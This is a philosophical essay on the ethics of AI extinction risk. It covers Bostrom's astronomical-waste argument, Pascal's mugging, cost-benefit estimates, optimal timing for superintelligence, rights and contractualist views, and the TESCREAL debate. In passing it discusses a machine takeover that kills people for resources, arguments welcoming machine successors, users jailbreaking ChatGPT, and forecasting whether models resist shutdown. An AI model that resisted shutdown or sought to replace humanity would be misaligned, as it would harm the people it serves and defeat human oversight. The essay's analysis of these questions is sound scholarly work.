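Bostrom (2003) gave the utilitarian case in *Astronomical Waste*. A civilization with very advanced technology could use the energy of other stars to support people, so possible lives go unlived until it does. He estimates the loss using 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. Engineers might one day get 10^42 computing operations a second from each star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. That makes 10^25 simulated minds per star and 10^38 in the supercluster, or about 10^29 lives lost for every second of delay. If we doubt that a simulation could be a person and instead assume ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

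Bostrom concludes from this that utilitarians should prioritise safety rather than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and our choices might delay space settlement by only a few decades. If the resources last a billion years, a utilitarian should accept a delay of about ten million years (1 per cent of that time), or longer, to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. He writes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians.

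The argument doesn't need every part of utilitarianism. Bostrom points out that someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty as well as pleasure will reach the same conclusion, as long as they count each additional good life about as much as the last and don't care less about lives in the distant future. But the critics are right that the argument depends on treating a life that never begins as a loss on the same scale as other losses of welfare, and many people reject that premise.

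Bostrom considers what follows if we count only the harm to existing people. Extinction would deprive each of the six billion people then alive of about 40 years of life. He puts this in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing the risk becomes "very important but not completely dominating". Some longtermists also doubt that reducing existential risk dominates other priorities. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the far future rival it in expected value, even if strong longtermism is true.

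### Pascal's mugging

The figure of 10^58 future lives, which Torres quotes, comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the passage reproduced in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, Bostrom assumes that our descendants surround the stars they can reach with solar collectors and use the power to run simulated people, and that no aliens get there first. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts the expected number at about 10^30, which allows for the chance that nothing so ambitious ever happens.

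Numbers this large lead to Pascal's mugging, the problem behind Torres's example of the sneeze. Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007, when he was worrying about machines. In *Pascal's Mugging*, he imagines an AI that calculates small probabilities that you or I would ignore. Tiny differences between those probabilities could then determine everything the AI did.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that he will keep this promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal has a good answer, which is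 that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to have the money.

The mugger then says he has magical powers and can give Pascal any number of extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised at 1 in 10^16. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises 10^18 happy days, which have an expected value of 10^18 ÷ 10^16, or 100 days. Pascal admits he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

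Pascal could have kept his wallet by giving up his assumption that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. If no amount of happiness could be worth more to him than a million ordinary happy days, the offer would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. He could also ignore very small probabilities, but then he would have no reason to wear a seat belt on a short drive. Or he could insist that his confidence in the mugger must fall as fast as the promises grow, though it is hard to say why it should fall at exactly that rate.

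In Pascal's Mugging, the mugger offers the happy days to Pascal alone, so an egoist could fall for the trick. So could a paperclip maximizer, if the mugger promised paperclips. The problem comes from maximizing a quantity that has no upper limit, whether or not that quantity is other people's welfare. Impartial concern for future people makes the problem harder to avoid because there could be a huge number of them without any magic.

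Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, illustrates this with a scene in a pub. A stranger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organization is about to release a plague. A brewery that also develops vaccines could stop it, but needs another two pounds for its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the pint a one in a million chance of making the difference, so the overall chance is one in a quadrillion. But if a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, ten quadrillion people will live in that period. The pint therefore saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that there is a 99 per cent chance that something else will kill off humanity first. Even then, the pint saves a tenth of a life in expectation, which is very cheap at two pounds.

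The stranger then warns Pascal that he will face the same calculation everywhere. If he drives to one grocer, he might collide with a diplomat who is about to arrange a peace treaty. Pascal can invent an equally silly danger for the other grocer, but the two dangers are unlikely to cancel exactly. With so many lives at stake, even a tiny difference determines where he shops.

### Counting only the living

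About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all of them, the expected number of deaths is 82 million, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. This calculation leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet, and one can accept it without thinking welfare is the only thing that matters.

The table compares how many lives a project would save in expectation, depending on how much it lowers the chance of extinction.

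| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Counting 8.2 billion living people | Counting 10^58 future lives as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82 million | 10^56 |
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | 10^52 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 10^49 |
| 1 in 10^20 | Less than a ten-billionth of a life | 10^38 |

Suppose the same money would certainly save 10,000 people from malaria. If we count only living people, the AI project is better when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 820,000. If we also count 10^58 future lives, a reduction of more than one in 10^54 is enough, or more than one in 10^26 with Newberry's much smaller number. Nobody could tell whether a project had made a difference that small.

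A difference of one in 820,000 would be hard to detect too, but it isn't absurd to think a project could achieve it. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, the project would have to reduce it by only about one part in 82,000. So a person who thinks that the danger is substantial and that work on it helps a little can justify the work without counting future people. If the danger were only one in a billion, removing it completely would save just eight living people in expectation, so the case for the work would depend on future people.

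Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a fuller calculation for the United States. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of a world population of under nine billion. They conclude that Americans have on average about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one of these disasters in the next decade, about ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

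They then consider a package of precautions that includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, early detection of new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, which amounts to about 181,500 lives saved across 330 million people.

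The US Department of Transportation values each life saved at about $7 million to $16.5 million when it assesses safety policies. At the lowest figure, the lives the package would save are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that all the benefit comes at the end of the decade and discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The package would therefore be worth its cost even if nobody cared about foreigners or future generations.

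The calculation is less secure for AI than for the whole package. Most of the money would go to biological defences, which Shulman and Thornley think would be worth buying just to prevent pandemics like COVID-19. They call their estimates for AI the most speculative, and they support the figure of 0.1 points mainly by calling it a low bar. But AI safety and governance would cost at most $10 billion of the total. By their method, that spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe in the decade by about one in 65,000.

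Someone who believes in strict rights could still object, as Loi and colleagues did, to putting every consideration into one sum. Cost-benefit analysis resembles utilitarianism in adding up gains to different people. But it values a life by what people will accept or pay for small changes in their own risk, such as the extra wages they want for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley point out that even entirely selfish Americans have reason to want the package.

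Counting future people makes a larger difference to how much the living should give up. Shulman and Thornley say that a government which treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have reason to cut pensions, medical care and parks. It could spend the money on underground colonies whose residents would be permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilization. They expect such a government would soon lose the support of most of its citizens. They advise longtermists to ask instead for the measures that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

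### Would the living choose to wait?

Concern for living people can also be a reason to build dangerous machines sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist and finds that a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what we wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building one to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

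In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Building it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If better medicine added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

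The danger still matters a great deal in this model, since every percentage point of risk removed adds 14 years to each person's life expectancy. But each person also has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year of waiting, assuming 40 years of life expectancy and a constant death rate. If the risk from building superintelligence today is 20 per cent, waiting a year is worthwhile only if safety research brings the risk below about 18 per cent. The total utilitarian in *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, would accept a delay of ten million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

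When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. He often favours developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it fully. So critics who persuade people to stop counting future generations could weaken the case for a long pause in AI development, although most of them don't want AI to develop faster.

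In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, but that it may be part of a more complicated view. One commenter expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65.

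### Killing people without their agreement

Someone who believes in rights can object to a company launching a superintelligence even if Bostrom's numbers are correct and the launch would raise everyone's life expectancy. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the patient would probably live longer. The launch would likewise risk the lives of eight billion people, most of whom have had no say in the matter.

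Everyone imposes some risk on others, though. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians without asking them, but few people think that all driving violates rights. A defender of rights therefore has to explain which risks are permissible. One answer is that driving is permissible because the risks are small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and a careless driver can compensate the victim or the family. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is not a small risk, and nobody would be left to compensate. This objection doesn't involve adding up lives, and it would apply even if the launch endangered only one town.

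Contractualists also reject the utilitarian sum. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People object on their own behalf, and their objections don't combine into a total. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies this to four possible reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two.

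On this reading of contractualism, we would have little to complain about if everyone freely decided not to have children and died peacefully in old age. But a machine that killed us for our resources would wrong each of its victims. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, observe that Finneron-Burns's argument, like a similar one by Johann Frick, depends on an assumption about merely possible people. Someone who rejects that assumption may think extinction even worse than Finneron-Burns does, but the deaths alone would make a takeover wrong.

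Contractualists have trouble with small risks. A one in a million chance of extinction gives each of us only a one in a million chance of dying, which is a weak complaint, though it amounts to 8,200 expected deaths. Some contractualists avoid this result by considering the complaints of whoever would actually die. Others judge by the risk each person faces beforehand, so for them minor risks of extinction matter less than they do under Shulman and Thornley's method, but a risk of 1 or 10 per cent still gives everybody a serious complaint.

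People who aren't contractualists may also care about the end of civilization. A musician can hope that somebody will still play Bach in 500 years without thinking that each additional listener makes the world better. Religious believers can have their own reasons. Catholic teaching rejects consequentialism, which Pope John Paul II criticized in a 1993 encyclical. Yet *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, mentions researchers' fears that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival and treats the danger as serious. That passage is about weapons, so it doesn't support Omohundro's prediction, but its concern for human life isn't utilitarian.

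### What if the machines have good lives?

Total utilitarians may even have less reason than other people to fear a machine takeover. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom compares a universe full of worthwhile lives with one in which nobody uses its resources. If an asteroid killed us, the universe might be left empty, whereas machines that killed us could go on to build a civilization. If the machines were conscious and their lives went well, a total utilitarian would count those lives as much as ours, and there might be far more of them.

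Suppose a human future would contain 100 units of welfare and a machine future 90. A total utilitarian would then count an asteroid that killed all eight billion people as a loss of 100 units, but a machine takeover that killed them all as a loss of only 10. If the machine future contained 110 units, the utilitarian would count the same takeover as an improvement.

Some effective altruists take this possibility seriously. They point out that consciousness may have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, which suggests that it isn't a rare accident. They add that even a paperclip maximizer might enjoy its work. Machines that learn from human writing may also pick up many of our ideas about what is valuable. Humans, however, are not very good utilitarians. Most people spend their money on themselves and their families, and most eat meat although they dislike the suffering it causes. A future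 under human control might therefore contain much less welfare than it could.

Other utilitarians reply that the machines might feel nothing. A system can be good at planning without being able to feel joy, and a universe full of such systems would be worth no more to a utilitarian than an empty one. These utilitarians also think we should keep our options open, because people couldn't reverse a takeover. If people stay in control and later find that machines can have wonderful lives, they can still make room for them.

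Another reply concerns who would create happiness on purpose. If humanity holds a thousand of a million possible sets of values, including a utilitarian's, and each of the thousand gets an equal share of the future, utilitarian values get one thousandth of it. A misaligned AI with a thousand sets chosen at random from the million would have only a one in a thousand chance of including the utilitarian's, so their expected share would be one millionth. This difference matters if people who set out to create happiness can produce far more of it than would arise as a by-product.

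For a total utilitarian, the advantage of human control over machine control shrinks if machines learn their values from us, because those values would not be random. It also shrinks if human values keep changing, as they have over the past 500 years, when hardly anyone was a utilitarian at the start. The total utilitarian must therefore form a view on machine consciousness and the values of future people before judging how bad a takeover would be. Someone who objects to the killing itself doesn't need to answer these questions. Carlsmith's worry that utilitarian machines would replace us with hedonium also arises from the total utilitarian's indifference to who enjoys the welfare.

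Some people welcome machine successors. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, has argued that we should prepare for AI to succeed humanity rather than resist it. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Torres calls people who would accept or welcome the replacement of our species "pro-extinctionists" and strongly opposes them. Since Torres also rejects utilitarianism and longtermism, this opposition can't come from a wish to fill the universe with happy people.

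### Does fear of extinction crowd out other harms?

People who agree that extinction would be terrible may still think the risk of it gets too much attention. Timnit Gebru calls talk of existential risk a diversion, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather concentrate on misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy. This objection doesn't depend on any view about utilitarianism, but it assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to others.

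In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct the objection from press articles. Talk of extinction supposedly encourages hype and investment, and lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. Companies can then keep public discussion on the future, and politicians write laws for systems that don't exist yet. If this happens, the argument goes, people neglect the harm AI does now.

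Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think it more likely that ChatGPT both attracted the investors and alarmed the people who warn about extinction. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. Many AI executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction, but so did academics, politicians and campaigners who had no AI company to protect. Uuk, one of Swoboda's colleagues on the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so he isn't a neutral judge, though anyone can check the point about ChatGPT.

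The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the objection in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were in any case much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

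These experiments measured what people worry about after reading headlines, and worry isn't limited the way money and parliamentary time are. A foundation can't spend the same million dollars on superintelligence and on a campaign against biased policing software. Some measures would help with both, since outside testers could look for discrimination and deception in the same model. But someone who counts only people alive today, and has to choose, may reasonably pick the policing campaign if they think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone or that the money would do little to prevent it.

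## Are the argument's authors utilitarians, and would that count against it?

Many people who worry about machines seizing resources hold views close to utilitarianism. The evidence for this comes mostly from surveys of effective altruists and rationalists, which cover the argument's readers and supporters better than its authors.

When Rethink Charity (2019) surveyed effective altruists, 80.7 per cent identified with consequentialism, especially the utilitarian kind. The sample of 2,513 people leaned towards subscribers to the movement's own media, so it may overrepresent the most committed effective altruists.

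Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community to improve how people reason, and many of its members use the online forum LessWrong. In *2022 Survey Results*, which covers 186 of the forum's users, 61.7 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. Another 14.4 per cent chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and 5.6 per cent chose deontology, on which some acts are wrong even if they would have the best results. The share of consequentialists was about the same a year later, when three times as many people took part.

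Academic philosophers are much more evenly divided. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 30.6 per cent of 1,741 philosophers favoured consequentialism, 32.1 per cent deontology and 37.0 per cent virtue ethics. Respondents could choose more than one view, and 21.4 per cent chose consequentialism alone. By that measure, consequentialists are about three times as common on LessWrong as among philosophers, and nearly four times as common among effective altruists.

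The label covers a range of views, though. When PhilPeople asked the philosophers about the footbridge case, only 22 per cent said one ought to push the man, fewer than favoured consequentialism. So at least about a quarter of the consequentialists did not endorse the act critics most often associate with the theory.

None of these surveys has separate results for AI safety researchers. In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who were not doing technical alignment work. It measured how much they valued tradition, compassion and liberty, but not whether they were utilitarians. The alignment researchers put more weight on liberty and less on compassion than the effective altruists did. Both results are weak evidence about whether the researchers are utilitarians, since Mill was a utilitarian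 who wrote a famous defence of liberty.

On average, the effective altruists AE Studio surveyed thought global health and animal welfare were more promising causes than AI risk. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, though they expected more than 40 per cent of their fellow members to agree. If utilitarianism alone led people to put AI first, we would expect such a consequentialist movement to do so. But AE Studio had left alignment researchers out of this group, which removed many of the people most worried about AI.

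### What the authors have said

Yudkowsky accepts adding up harms across people, which is the part of utilitarianism that many critics dislike most. As Brennan recounts, Torres criticizes him for arguing that it is better to torture one person than to let an enormous number of people, more than there are atoms in the universe, each get a speck of dust in the eye. Suppose a speck does one unit of harm and the torture does a trillion trillion units. With about 10^80 people, the specks do far more harm in total. A contractualist would answer that nobody can reasonably object to a speck of dust if the alternative is somebody else's torture, no matter how many people get specks.

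But Yudkowsky doesn't think happiness is all that matters. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) cites Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* for the idea that even a small departure from human values could be disastrous. Yudkowsky's example is a mind that has nearly all our values but never gets bored, and so replays one perfect experience for ever. A hedonist would have little objection to that future, but Yudkowsky thinks it would be almost worthless. He has also argued that people should obey rules such as the one against killing innocents even when breaking them seems likely to do more good, because people so easily deceive themselves about this.

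Bostrom gave the utilitarian case for preventing extinction, but he has also tried to work out how to act when one isn't sure which moral theory is true. Bostrom (2009) describes an imaginary parliament in which consequentialist, deontological, contractarian and other theories have delegates in proportion to their probability. Someone who is 50 per cent confident in utilitarianism, 30 per cent in deontology and 20 per cent in virtue ethics would give them 50, 30 and 20 of 100 delegates, who then bargain and vote. The utilitarian delegates might get money for preventing extinction by promising the deontologists never to lie to raise it.

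This arrangement limits how far astronomical numbers can dominate. If votes were weighted by the stakes under each theory, a utilitarian who believed 10^58 lives were at stake would win every vote, even with one delegate in a thousand. In Bostrom's parliament, that delegate has one vote. Bostrom calls the model a kind of metaphor and doesn't claim it is exactly right, but a convinced utilitarian would not need it.

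Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, comes close to utilitarianism when he considers how a machine should serve many people. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he starts from Harsanyi's proposal to add up everyone's preferences, then goes through the objections to it. But that discussion is part of his remedy. His argument for the danger, about a coffee-fetching robot, involves no view about how to weigh different people's interests.

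Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the book about Sable, argued in his 2014 essay *On Caring* that our feelings can't keep up with large numbers, so we should sometimes act on the numbers even when the feelings are missing. Utilitarians would agree, but so would most people who think a flood that kills thousands is much worse than one that kills ten. Carlsmith takes the danger seriously and thinks a pure utilitarian with enough power would also be dangerous.

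Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, write that alignment research "expresses mainly utilitarian values" because it aims to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. That description fits some of the research's supporters well. But anyone trying to stop a machine from killing everybody is trying to protect the greatest number, whatever their moral theory, so the research agenda is weak evidence of the researchers' ethics.

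### Outsiders and funders

People with no connection to effective altruism have reached similar conclusions. In 1960, half a century before effective altruism had a name, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we build a machine we can't easily interrupt, we had better be sure we give it the purpose we really want. Bristow and colleagues trace the alignment community's concerns partly to problems in control theory from that period.

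The best-known recent example is Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the methods behind today's AI and became publicly alarmed only late in his career. Häggström quotes him calling bias and discrimination a less serious threat than the possibility that digital minds will replace us as the most intelligent beings. Hinton's alarm shows that one can come to fear this danger through computer science, though it doesn't prove that the danger is real.

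Much of the money for AI safety work comes from people close to the movements. AE Studio describes Open Philanthropy as a key funder, and infers that it considers extinction risks much more important than effective altruists in general do. AI companies also employ safety researchers, and AE Studio's sample included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Brennan says Open Philanthropy spreads its money between causes that help people now and causes that mostly affect the future. Brennan thinks a funder should work like someone picking apples, who does better to take the easy ones from many trees than to strip the tree with the most apples.

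The critics' factual claim is partly right. Consequentialists are heavily overrepresented among effective altruists and rationalists, and donors connected with effective altruism have paid for much of the work. But nobody seems to have measured how many alignment researchers are utilitarians, and the leading authors differ in their moral views.

### Does it matter where a belief came from?

To reject a belief because of its origin is to commit the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but he was right that benzene molecules are rings. Likewise, Omohundro's argument would be no worse if he had thought of it while reading Bentham.

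The origin of a belief can still matter to someone who relies on other people's judgement. Most of us can't assess every argument about AI for ourselves, so we count the agreement of informed people as evidence. How much it should count depends on whether they would have agreed anyway. Let H be the hypothesis that the convergence argument is sound and E the fact that a group of experts endorses it. Then

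P(H | E) = P(E | H)P(H) / [P(E | H)P(H) + P(E | not H)P(not H)]

Suppose you think the argument has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, and that the experts would be 90 per cent likely to endorse it if it were sound and 30 per cent likely if it weren't. Their endorsement then raises your confidence to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27), or 25 per cent. If you then learn that their ideology would have made them 90 per cent likely to endorse it either way, your confidence returns to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.81), or 10 per cent.

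So the discovery removes the support that the experts' endorsement gave the argument, leaving it as credible as it was before they endorsed it. The discovery would count against the argument only if these experts were more likely to endorse it if it were unsound than if it were sound.

### How the authors' outlook could mislead them

A shared outlook can affect which dangers people study. AE Studio's alignment researchers were 84 per cent male, and some of them described their field as small, insular and too dependent on a few leading thinkers. In Rethink Charity's survey, 87 per cent of effective altruists identified as white. Bristow and colleagues describe critics who suspect that such people will underrate harms that fall mainly on minorities. For example, if a biased system gives someone a bad credit score or keeps them from getting a job, an alignment researcher may label this "misalignment"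 and return to studying superintelligence.

One could test this by giving the same anonymous research proposals to panels with different backgrounds and moral views. Every panel would see the same estimates of how likely each harm was and how many people it would affect. If the utilitarians preferred the work on superintelligence and the others didn't, their values would explain the difference. If the panels agreed, the original dispute was probably about the estimates.

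An outlook can also make one picture of a machine seem more natural than another. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of human-level AI reflects somebody's view of what is worth doing. OpenAI defines AGI by "economically valuable work". DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether it can go into an ordinary American home and make coffee.

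People who have Suleyman's test in mind will easily believe that intelligent machines acquire resources, because a machine must acquire them to pass. Wozniak's test doesn't suggest this. Similarly, people who already think of ethics as promoting the good may find it more obvious that an agent is something that promotes its goals as far as possible. Bostrom could reply that he doesn't need to call the machine intelligent, as long as it is good at planning. That is a fair answer about definitions, but whether capable machines will plan like maximizers is an empirical question. Researchers could test this by training agents on tasks with a natural end, such as making coffee, leaving spare money and computers within reach, and seeing whether the more capable agents take them.

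The authors' outlook may most affect their estimates of probabilities that nobody can calculate. People surrounded by others who expect disaster may raise their own estimates without any new evidence, and they can misjudge what those others think. Most of AE Studio's alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years but thought most of their colleagues did. A newcomer who adopted the apparent consensus would have copied an opinion that most people in the field didn't hold. AI has since advanced so quickly that the supposed consensus may turn out closer to the truth, but the newcomer would have been right by luck.

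To look for this kind of bias, one could ask longtermists and others to forecast events that will soon be settled, such as whether a particular kind of model will resist shutdown in a specified test next year. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the model resists, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 and one of 30 per cent scores 0.49. If longtermists consistently forecast more trouble than occurred, we should trust their estimates of extinction less. A good record on small questions would be only modest evidence for those estimates, because nobody can score forecasts of extinction.

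### One ideology or a shared conversation?

Brennan thinks that Torres confuses what people believe with what they take for granted in their discussions. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. Torres and Gebru put both men in the TESCREAL bundle. Brennan agrees that they share some assumptions, such as that AI will do much to determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would similarly notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. Learning the term "liberal democracy" would help the peasant, but he couldn't use it to predict how anyone would vote.

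Effective altruists can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and Brennan says this isn't unusual. AE Studio's results on longtermism support the point. About a quarter of effective altruists wanted longtermist causes to be their movement's main focus, and one would expect far more if the bundle were a single ideology.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a similar concern from a position much closer to Torres's. They want communities to have a democratic say in what machines people build, and they don't defend the AI companies. They warn that sceptics about AGI, among whom they count Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. They give this warning only briefly, at the start of a paper about definitions, and don't show that Gebru and Torres make the mistake. But their examples show how much the people who talk about AGI disagree, even about what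 it would be.

Torres has an answer to the point about Yudkowsky and Andreessen. According to Häggström, Torres said in a 2024 podcast that people who want to slow AI down can't be trusted, because they have the same roots as those who want to speed it up, and they will join the race to superintelligence once they think alignment is solved. Torres regards that race as a Western and colonial project that can't lead to anything good.

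Torres is predicting how people will act, and their past associations are relevant to that, so citing them isn't simply the genetic fallacy. Häggström finds some support for the prediction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement on extinction and kept racing. Until about 2022, he says, even safety researchers hardly dared to suggest slowing down, for fear of looking like Luddites. Yudkowsky's hope of reaching the stars also suggests that he would not want to go without advanced technology forever. If the prediction is correct, Torres has a reason to expect the alliance to break up later, but no reason to think that a misaligned machine would be harmless or to refuse Yudkowsky's help in stopping one now.

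Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI may kill us within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This goes too far, because philosophy matters in Brennan's own example. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says that this should lead most people to give climate change a bit more priority, but that longtermists who accept it should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. The two groups agree about the facts but would give up different amounts because their philosophies differ.

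Brennan is more convincing about what longtermists actually do. Brennan says hardly anyone has rearranged their life around AI while putting the chance of its arriving in the next two centuries at one in a billion. Many in these communities talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion even if one can't find the mistake in it. Brennan's reason for getting off resembles Yudkowsky's reason for keeping to rules. Someone who concludes that genocide is justified because it might prevent extinction is much more likely to have made an error than to be right. Brennan admits that nobody has a good principle for choosing where to get off. Torres and Crary could reasonably answer that this makes such reasoning dangerous, since someone else may follow it all the way to the monstrous conclusion.

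### AI ethics and AI safety

The quarrel over TESCREAL is part of a longer-running one between two groups of researchers. People in AI ethics mostly study harms from existing systems, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy, while people in AI safety mostly study what might happen when machines compete with us for control. Häggström, who belongs mainly to the safety side, expected to find each group telling the other to be quiet, but he found that nearly all such demands came from the ethics side.

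He also doubts that warnings about extinction take attention away from ethics, since they may make people more interested in the effects of AI generally. He cites two preliminary studies from 2023. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew after the extinction warnings that spring, although many other things were changing at the time. The other, an experiment, found that people became more supportive of work on ethical problems after reading about AI safety.

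Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of making the quarrel worse by quoting Hinton's remark about the greater threat without its ending, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Omitting those words makes Hinton seem not to care about present harms. This is a serious complaint about how they treat an opponent, but it doesn't affect their other evidence about eugenics and funding.

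Häggström would like ethicists and safety researchers to work together against those who want AI companies to race ahead without regulation. He takes up an argument Scott Alexander made soon after the release of ChatGPT, when users were already tricking it into producing racist slurs and drug recipes. Alexander argued that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them have the same immediate problem, which is that the companies can't control what they build. Häggström also thinks his side should talk less about future generations. He still accepts the longtermist argument, but he finds it a needlessly roundabout way to tell people that a machine might kill them and their families within years.

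### The same test for the critics

Critics have moral and political commitments too, and their opponents have used these against them. Häggström suggests that many ethicists see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups, and so find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone alike. He calls this explanation speculative, and turns to psychology because he thinks the ethicists rarely offer good arguments against the danger. That may be true of the people he has debated, but Thorstad and Gallow have offered careful arguments, which his theory about identity politics doesn't address.

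Torres has accused longtermists of sacrificing living people to a utopia, but has also proposed "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and called for an end to economic growth. Brennan responds that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96 per cent today, and that premature babies and people on ventilators depend on our control of nature. Torres would also need a way to enforce a ban on AI research, and Brennan doubts this is possible without the threat of military force, which Torres condemns in Yudkowsky's proposal.

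Brennan acknowledges that Torres may hold these views less strongly than stated. If Torres does hold them, they are a good reason to reject Torres's plans for society. But Brennan also says that Torres's whole critique comes from a rejection of technological progress, which is the kind of argument Brennan objects to when Torres uses it. Whether Torres's report about the Kenyan workers' pay is true doesn't depend on Torres's views about economic growth.

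Bristow and colleagues say that AI ethics researchers tend to be egalitarians or prioritarians, who care most about the people who are worst off. These values probably influence which systems they choose to examine. Suppose one of them reports that a hiring program discriminates against black applicants. The company would do better to test the program than to reply that an egalitarian would say that. It could send the program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how many of each get an interview.
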